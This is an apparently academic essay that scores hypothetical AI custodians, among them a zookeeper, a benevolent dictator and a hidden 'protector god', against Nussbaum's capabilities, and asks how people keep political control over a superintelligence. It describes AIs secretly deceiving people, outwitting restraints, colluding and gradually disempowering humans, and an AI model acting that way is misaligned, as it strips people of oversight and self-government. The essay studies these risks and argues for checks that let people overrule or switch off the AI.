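The protector god shows a limit of the eyeball test. Sparrow notes that the test is a guide to whether people are dominated only if they have an accurate sense of their relationships. People who don't know that the AI exists have no reason to flatter it and could all look one another in the eye, so they would pass the test even though the AI controlled their future.

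An AI that acts as a protector god, secretly arranging people's successes, treats adults like children who can't cope with the truth, because it hides its role from them for their own good. Many would be deeply upset to find out. The objection that it humiliates nobody because nobody knows about it would be reasonable for a chicken, which can't understand its status, but adults can understand theirs.

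### Whether games are enough

Play would probably be the easiest capability for an AI to supply, because many people who get too little of it lack time or money. A custodian that did all the housework would immediately help the overworked women Nussbaum has in mind.

Counting only hours of entertainment could mislead an assessor. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that a follow-up four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended found the word games more habit-forming than the AI companion. A powerful AI could make far more absorbing games, and people who played them fourteen hours a day because they couldn't stop would have plenty of recreation but little real opportunity to choose it.

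In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could drop the ball into the hole by hand, but she accepts rules against this because they make golf possible. On this definition, a custodian can spoil a game by making people play it or by secretly removing the obstacles. A chess program that always loses narrowly might please its opponent for fifty years, but the opponent would probably feel cheated if he found out.

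Suits also imagined a Utopia where machines provide everything people need, so nobody has to work. He argued that people there would spend their lives playing games. Someone might build a house by hand, but this would be a game because he could have had one without effort. A scientist could work on a problem the machines had already solved, much as people do crosswords somebody else has set.

At the end of Suits's account of Utopia, the Grasshopper, who defends a life of games, has a vision in which people decide that such a life isn't worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones and that old scientific problems need solving again. Eventually they ban the machines. If Suits is right, a custodian could give people endless good games and they could still want something else.

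The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks a similar question in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a world where technology can do everything better than people can. People would lose paid work, and they might also no longer need to exercise to become fit or study to learn, because a pill or a brain treatment might give the same results. Machines might also be better at bringing up children. Bostrom thinks that people could still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they value for their own sake and purposes that they give one another. For example, a friend might want you to make her something yourself, which a machine couldn't do for you.

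This last suggestion seems especially promising, because it means human effort could still matter to somebody even if nobody's survival depended on it. A girl who wants her father to come to her concert won't be satisfied with a robot. A football team needs its goalkeeper to turn up, even if little depends on the match. But these purposes require people who care about one another. If artificial companions drew people apart, they would make play less meaningful too.

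Some evidence suggests that people can enjoy an activity even when machines do it much better. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet people still play chess and admire the best human players. But chess players are also needed elsewhere in their lives, so this doesn't show that games would be enough on their own.

Games probably satisfy the play item if people can choose them freely, stop when they like and play with one another. Suits's unhappy utopians may lack something else on Nussbaum's list, such as a real say in how they live, which an assessor shouldn't expect play to provide.

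### Scores for the three scenarios

Growiec's AI isn't in the table because he describes its aims, not how people would live under it. Some of the scores depend on assumptions about details, such as whether the zookeeper's humans can choose who they spend time with.

| Item | Zookeeper | Benevolent dictator | Protector god |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily integrity | Fails on movement if people can't leave. Probably fails on reproduction, because the AI decides how many people to keep. | Passes on movement between sectors. Fails on safety from the AI itself. No score for reproduction. | Passes on everyday movement. Fails on safety if stopping an attack would reveal the AI. No score for reproduction unless an assessor can rule out secret matchmaking. |
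| Affiliation: living with others | Passes only if people can choose their company. | Passes if people can find and keep human friends. | Passes, on the same condition. |
| Affiliation: equal worth | Fails, because it treats people as exhibits. | Fails unless people can hold it to its rules. | Fails, because it deceives people about who is in charge. |
| Play | Could pass with enough space, free time and company. | Passes. There is even a sector for gaming. | Passes, if the AI doesn't secretly decide who wins. |

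In the three scenarios, the zookeeper's humans complain, most of the dictator's subjects approve, and many people under the protector god don't know they have a custodian. An assessor who relied on complaints would find only the zookeeper's failures.

The protector god could prevent more assaults if it were willing to show itself, but it stays hidden so that everyone can go on feeling in control, and some people get hurt as a result. They might agree to this if it asked them, but it can't ask without revealing itself.

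## Judging practical reason and control over the environment under an AI custodian

A custodian can largely provide bodily integrity, affiliation and play by supplying what people need and leaving them alone. Practical reason and control over one's environment depend on who decides how people live, so a custodian may have to give up some of its own power to provide them.

### What the two capabilities require

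Practical reason is the capability to plan one's own life, which Nussbaum says requires freedom of conscience. Control over one's environment means having an effective say in politics, along with free speech and the right to organise. It also means having property, fair access to work, protection from unwarranted searches, and work in which people can use their own judgement.

In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum says that practical reason organises the other capabilities, because someone who plans her life chooses among them and decides which matter most. Nussbaum told McCordick that living beings want to be "active architects of their own lives". A woman may give up most of her free time to become a cellist, or leave her friends for a job abroad. A custodian could instead give her music, friends and work in the amounts it had calculated would suit her. She might be above the threshold for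 each, but the custodian would have decided what her life was for.

An AI custodian might predict much better than a person in its care which life she would enjoy. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, gives a reason to let her choose anyway. Someone may be better suited to teaching than to surgery, yet have no single best profession. If several options are each no worse than the others, there is no right answer for an AI to find, and people develop their characters by choosing.

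Even when there is a right answer, it can matter who gives it. Tasioulas thinks people mainly want the most accurate cancer diagnosis, whoever makes it, but that a robot judge would lack something even if its sentences were less biased than a human's. Under the rule of law, citizens answer to one another, and a machine is not part of that relationship. By this reasoning, a custodian could take over diagnosis with little effect on either capability, but it should leave sentencing to people.

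A custodian meets the standard for practical reason if people have true information about their situation, several ways of life to choose from, and freedom to criticise all of them. Their actions must also affect whether their plans succeed. The information must cover the custodian itself, because a student can't sensibly decide whether to go into politics if she doesn't know that an AI will overrule any parliament she sits in. None of these conditions requires people to be as powerful as the AI, so even a very powerful AI could meet them, though it is less clear that it could ever meet the standard for control over the environment.

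### Whether people under a stronger AI fail by definition

If an AI has the last word on every political choice, nobody under it seems able to participate effectively in those choices. The zookeeper would get the same mark as a custodian that asked everyone's opinion and nearly always followed it. Control over the environment would then be useless as a criterion for telling good custody from bad.

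Sparrow would accept that every such custodian fails. He argues that a benevolent dictator who interferes only when it is in people's interests is still a dictator, and he concludes that people should halt research that might lead to superintelligence. His conclusion may be right, but it doesn't help anyone compare custodians once they exist.

Nussbaum's wording doesn't require people to be stronger than those who govern or protect them. An army could usually defeat the citizens it protects, yet in many countries it obeys a government they elected. An AI custodian therefore doesn't fail the assessment just because it is stronger than the people in its care. An assessor has to find out what would stop the AI from using that strength to override people's decisions.

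An AI custodian could reserve some matters for human self-rule, such as running schools, courts and towns, while it prevented wars and kept dangerous technology out of reach. Chandler and Lalonde's data on First Nations suggest that partial self-government may matter a great deal even when a much stronger state surrounds a community. But a custodian could reserve only trivial matters for people, so the assessor should first list the choices that affect people's lives most, such as how many children they may have and how they share out energy and land, and then check who makes them. The assessor should also check who can change which matters are reserved, because people don't control a matter if the AI can take it back as soon as it dislikes what they decide.

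People could also bind the AI with rules. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001) describes three ways in which citizens can control a government without doing anything themselves. The government may fear how they would react, it may respond to activists who represent them, or it may work under rules that make the rulers lose whenever citizens do. A superintelligence might have nothing to fear from people, and activists could only try to persuade it. The third method looks more promising. For example, the AI's energy supply could run out every year unless people voted to renew it.

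Sparrow doubts that any such limit would hold, because writers on superintelligence generally expect it to outwit attempts to restrain it. He considers an AI designed so that it cannot want to act against human interests, but points out that its fixed idea of those interests might come to differ from people's own. A better rule would bind the AI to a procedure that lets people keep changing their minds about what their interests are. Several AIs could perhaps enforce this rule on one another, though people would then depend on those AIs not colluding.

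A right to leave would help only if people had somewhere to go. People under the benevolent dictator can change sectors, but the same AI rules every sector. Escaping its rule would require other custodians, or land with enough resources where no custodian had any power. Even then, the right would mainly protect those able to move. And if the AI could retake the land at any time, the people who had left would be no safer than the Sentinelese, who depend on India to stay away.

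These replies suggest treating control as a matter of degree. Pettit himself says that independence from other people's favour comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for them to impose their will. An assessor could grade each important kind of decision separately:

| Grade | Who decides | What people can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI, without asking | Nothing |
| 1 | The AI, after consulting people | A chance to give reasons |
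| 2 | People, unless the AI overrules them | Their decisions, while the AI approves |
| 3 | People, and the AI can't overrule them without their agreement | Their decisions, including those the AI dislikes |
| 4 | People, who can also replace the AI or switch it off | Being able to end the arrangement |

A reasonable pass mark would be grade 3 for the choices that affect people most, with every adult having an equal say. Equality alone isn't enough, because people would also be equal if none of them had a say. Under this standard, a single AI that nobody could restrain would fail however kind it was, because of the lack of any check rather than its intelligence. The lower grades are still useful for comparing custodians that fail, since a population that moved from grade 0 to grade 2 would have gained a good deal.

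The difference between grades 2 and 3 is hard to test, because in both, people's decisions stand as long as the AI agrees with them. An assessor would have to look for decisions that the AI had opposed. If there were none in fifty years, people might have learned not to make decisions the AI would oppose.

### Whether a superintelligence could speak for people

Nussbaum argues that politics matters to animals even though they don't vote, because a creature with no legal standing has no say in what happens to it. She lets them take part through surrogates, which the law already allows for young children, people with profound cognitive disabilities and even corporations. A superintelligence could claim that it should represent people because they are to it as elephants are to us.

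The comparison fails because Nussbaum's thresholds depend on what a creature of that kind can do, not on how it compares with its keeper. An elephant needs a guardian in court because it can't follow a legal argument. Most adults can follow one, propose laws and vote, and they would keep these abilities even if something more intelligent existed. Superior skill alone doesn't justify surrogacy. A political scientist, for example, can't vote on behalf of her neighbours just because she knows more about politics.

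Nussbaum thinks animals, too, should have a say in how they are treated. She told McCordick that she disagrees with the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who regards animals as "passive citizens" who may benefit from good treatment but have no part in bringing it about. An AI custodian that looked after people's interests without giving them a say would therefore offer them less than Nussbaum wants for animals.

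Some future decisions might be too difficult for any human to understand, such as the terms of a treaty between superintelligences. People could still decide what they wanted from the treaty, much as voters choose energy policies without knowing nuclear physics. They might have an AI work out the details, provided they could choose and dismiss it. Some people, including infants, would need surrogates in any case. An AI could be a good surrogate, but somebody independent should be able to challenge its decisions.

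Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, points to Nussbaum's warning in *Frontiers of Justice* that talk of a disabled person's need for care is sometimes "a ruse", because the person could live independently if public spaces were better designed. A custodian could make the same excuse about political decisions. Before it says that a choice is too complicated for people, it should have tried to explain the options clearly and divide the problem into parts they can judge.

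The custodian might answer that Nussbaum often accepts paternalism. She would make children go to school, keep cats indoors and train dogs for their own good. People start wars, become addicted and ruin their health, so an AI that foresees these harms might seem entitled to prevent them.

Her reasons don't easily carry over to an AI custodian of people. Compulsory schooling is meant to produce adults who can make their own choices, so it can't justify a guardianship that never ends. Unlike a cat, which can't weigh the pleasure of roaming against the risk of traffic, a person can consider the dangers of mountaineering and go anyway. The AI could warn the climber, and it might reasonably stop her if she was delirious. Beyond that, it would need a reason other than its greater intelligence for replacing her judgement about her life with its own.

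Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, makes a stronger case for a dominant AI. He imagines a future in which technology slowly corrupts people until they decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxuries. In one version, a friendly AI cannot act against them, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In another, the AI stops them. The second future is clearly better, and Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as possible while still allowing someone to interfere when that is right.

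Luck is right that nobody should be free to massacre others. But his example is about protecting third parties, which human laws also do, so it doesn't support overruling people for their own good. It also doesn't show that the AI should be free of all checks in other matters. A custodian could have the power to stop an attack on aliens without the power to close schools or cancel elections.

Luck also asks whether someone who objects to a friendly AI's power should object to God's existence for the same reason. People who want God to exist presumably don't object to it. But the God he describes is perfectly good by definition, whereas people would have to establish an AI's goodness only from its behaviour and what they knew of its design. Luck isn't confident that an AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

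### Whether a revocable opportunity is a capability

Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who spends his income on his poor subjects, perhaps on a whim. They have plenty of food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment at the best hospitals abroad. He doesn't mind if they turn any of it down. Pettit says the subjects have good prospects of living well but not the capability to do so, because the ruler can stop whenever he likes. An AI custodian might be much like this ruler.

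Sen thinks people can be free even when others do the work for them, as long as their own preferences decide what happens. The police may protect someone's liberty by preventing muggings, for example. Sen requires that people's preferences would still decide what happens if they wanted something else. Otherwise, a prisoner could make himself free just by coming to like prison.

Pettit extends this reasoning to favour. Suppose a subject gets what she wants only while she pleases the ruler. If this counted as freedom, she could make herself freer by learning to enjoy flattering him. Pettit finds that absurd and concludes that people are free only if they would still get what they prefer without anyone's goodwill.

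Sen replied in *Symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy* (Sen 2001). Qizilbash sets out the main part of the reply, which concerns a disabled woman in three situations. In the first, nobody helps her, so she can't leave her house. In the second, volunteers always help her, and she goes out whenever she wants. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Pettit would say she is unfree in the first two. Sen thinks a measure of capability should record the large difference between being stuck at home and being able to go out. He regards dependence on goodwill as a separate aspect of freedom.

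Qizilbash argues that Nussbaum's list can also distinguish the volunteers from the servants, because depending on volunteers might damage the woman's self-respect, which the list includes under affiliation. This narrows the gap between the two views. But Nussbaum considers unequal dependence normal, since everyone starts as an infant and many people need care again later. A woman supported by kind volunteers and good laws may have no trouble respecting herself.

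For most items on the list, Sen's view seems more accurate. If children are playing in a park that the AI could close tomorrow, an assessor should count their play as a real capability and record the insecurity separately. But the AI's power to revoke an opportunity does much more damage to political control. If the AI can cancel any vote it dislikes, people don't control the outcome today and so lack a real capability to govern, even if it never cancels one.

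Pettit also argues that a custodian with the power to force people to accept health care could presumably stop them from getting it too. People would then have good reason to keep the custodian happy, even if it had only ever made them healthier.

In *Disadvantage* (2007), Wolff and de-Shalit, from whom Nussbaum took the idea of capability security, write of secure functionings. They are concerned with how likely a loss is and what the risk does to people's lives. Someone who may lose her home, for example, might put off having children or avoid complaining about her landlord, so the risk harms her even if she never loses it. Unlike Pettit, they can therefore treat a sufficiently reliable custodian as providing security.

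Even a small annual risk adds up. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance each year of withdrawing people's rights. Someone who lives for 80 years then has a 55% chance of losing them. At 0.1% a year, that chance falls to about 8%, but humanity still has a 63% chance of losing its rights within 1,000 years. A custodian meant to look after people indefinitely therefore has to be extremely reliable. Nobody could confirm a risk that low from its past behaviour, which is a good reason to want checks that don't depend on its character.

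### What happened in nursing homes

Nursing homes are useful evidence because their residents are often comfortable, safe and dependent on staff who make most decisions for them. In *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied 91 residents on two floors of a home in Connecticut. On one floor, the administrator told residents they were responsible for arranging their rooms, deciding how to spend their time and saying what they wanted changed. Each could choose a plant to look after and a night to see a film. On the other floor, the administrator said it was the staff's job to make residents happy. The staff handed out plants that nurses would water, and told residents which night to see the film.

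Three weeks later, 93% of the first group showed overall improvement, compared with 21% of the second. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 residents on the first floor had died (15%), and 13 of the 44 on the second (30%).

After Rodin and Langer later corrected an error in their analysis, the difference in deaths was only marginally significant. The experiment also compared just two floors, so any other difference between them, such as a particularly good nurse on one of them, could have affected the results. The administrator's talk may have encouraged residents in ways that had little to do with control.

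Richard Schulz (1976) tried to isolate the effect of control in an experiment on 40 residents of a retirement home, divided into four groups of ten. Students visited three of the groups for two months. One group decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Another got the same amount of visiting and knew the times in advance but couldn't choose them. Students dropped in on the third group unannounced, and the fourth had no visits. The groups with control or advance notice were healthier and more active than the other two, but did not differ significantly from each other. Perhaps residents benefited from having something to look forward to, whether or not they controlled it.

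The visits stopped when the experiment ended. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) reported that the two groups that had benefited then declined sharply, while the others stayed much the same. The groups were tiny, and the residents had lost company as well as control, so this isn't clear evidence that taking control away is worse than never giving it. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that Langer and Rodin's residents did better over time because the administrator had described their responsibility as lasting and their own, whereas Schulz's residents had depended on visitors who left.

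These results give a custodian some reason to offer people lasting control. But most residents improved even though choosing a plant and a film night gave them no power over the home's budget or rules. An AI custodian could therefore cheat by offering people only small choices. If those choices made people healthier and happier, the improvement would be poor evidence that they controlled anything important.

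### When people hand over control themselves

People might also give an AI control because it makes better decisions. Tasioulas cites a poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their parliamentarians with AI. Someone who lets an AI plan her holidays keeps her capability for practical reason if she can easily take the job back.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them meet their own goals, such as drinking less, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines the goals for them. The distinction works well for an assistant that a user can switch off, but it is harder to apply to a government, because a 49% minority who don't want an AI in parliament would get one anyway. A majority should be able to delegate to an AI only on the conditions it would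 set for any other official, with a fixed term and a way to dismiss the AI.

People may also lose control without voting to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to make and pass on ideas. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Each change can make the others harder to reverse. For example, companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying against laws that would protect people's incomes. No AI has to seize power for this to happen, and each step may look sensible to those who take it.

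People could still have property and votes under an AI custodian, and AI advisers could help them use both. Pensioners do fairly well in many democracies without working, but they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and courts and police forces made up of people protect their rights. Oil states may be a closer comparison, because some depend little on taxing their citizens and give them few political rights. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil, probably in part because it had strong institutions before it found any. This suggests that people should build checks on AI while institutions still need people.

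*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well existing AI assistants support human agency. It checks whether they ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating users' values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to users, encourage learning and keep social boundaries. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation. Language models helped write the questions and score the answers, so the results show how assistants respond to artificial requests, not how using them affects people.

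*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for signs that they might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead users to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and were more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. Even this low rate matters because very many people use such assistants. Users also tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them in these ways. The researchers used automated classifiers and mostly couldn't see what people did afterwards. Still, a custodian that trained itself on people's approval might learn to take over their decisions.

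In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. Some of the assistant's users did well, especially those who asked it to explain things. The experiment covered a single short task, and it's possible that nobody will need such skills once machines write all software.

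Skills of planning and self-government differ from other skills because people who lose them can't easily take control back. An adult who voluntarily delegates her decisions remembers making them, but her grandchildren might never learn how, and would then have no choice about delegating. Even if the law still allowed them to govern themselves and the AI were willing to step aside, they would lack the internal capability that combined capability requires.

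A custodian could reduce this danger by requiring each generation to renew any delegation to the AI. Children would learn to argue, budget and settle disputes before they could hand these tasks over. Towns might also run themselves without the AI for a month every few years, much as hospitals practise for power cuts. If a town couldn't manage, the assessor would lower its score for control, even if the AI had never refused it anything.

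### Completed scores for the three scenarios

Adding the two remaining capabilities completes the scores for Tegmark's scenarios. As before, some scores depend on details he doesn't specify.

| Item | Zookeeper | Benevolent dictator | Protector god |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily integrity | Fails on movement if people can't leave. | Passes on movement. Fails on safety from the AI. | Passes on everyday movement. Fails on safety if the AI lets attacks happen to stay hidden. |
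| Affiliation: living with others | Passes only if people can choose their company. | Passes if they can find and keep human friends. | Passes, on the same condition. |
| Affiliation: equal worth | Fails. | Fails unless people can hold it to its rules. | Fails. |
| Play | Could pass. | Passes. | Passes if the AI doesn't secretly decide who wins. |
| Practical reason | Probably fails. People know their situation but can plan very little. | Passes if people can study and criticise every way of life, including the dictator's rule. | Fails. People plan without knowing what decides whether their plans work. |
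| Control: political | Fails at grade 0. | Fails at grade 0 or 1, unless people can change its rules. | Fails at grade 2 at best. Governments seem independent, but the AI can secretly overrule them. |
| Control: material | Fails if the AI owns everything people use. | May pass on property. Fails on searches, because everyone wears a monitoring bracelet. | May pass on property and work. Fails on searches, because nobody can challenge surveillance they don't know about. |

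All three fail on political control, for different reasons and to different degrees. The benevolent dictator could improve most easily because it already rules openly. It could publish its rules, hand over some decisions and let an independent body control the bracelets. The protector god would have to reveal that it exists before it could offer anything similar.

### What the five items leave out

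A population could meet the standard for all five items and still have very few options for its future. Suppose an AI leaves the Earth to people forever, with firm guarantees of self-government, and takes the rest of the galaxy for itself. Everyone has friends, games, free movement and a vote on every law, but their descendants can never settle another planet, however much they want to. Nussbaum's thresholds describe a minimum, so her list is little help in judging this loss.

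The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1980) argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents shouldn't close off important choices before a child is old enough to make them. Something similar may apply to humanity, since people today probably can't list most of what later generations will want to do. An assessor could therefore ask which options the custodian has permanently closed, and whether it could have delayed those decisions or made them reversible.

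Preserving practical reason and control over the environment can't require a custodian to keep every option open. Every generation closes some, by building cities or letting languages die, and a few options, such as releasing a deadly virus, should stay closed. It also isn't obvious that people are owed a galaxy they have never visited. But an AI that takes nearly everything beyond the Earth should have to explain why it couldn't leave more.

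The five items also leave out whether people know the truth about matters that don't affect their plans, such as their own history. A custodian could teach everyone a false account of how it came to power and still let them live and vote as they chose. And the items leave out whether anyone needs what people do. The citizens of a well-run reserve might govern themselves ably for centuries while nothing outside it depended on them. Some would find this restful, but others might feel that humanity had given up useful work too soon.
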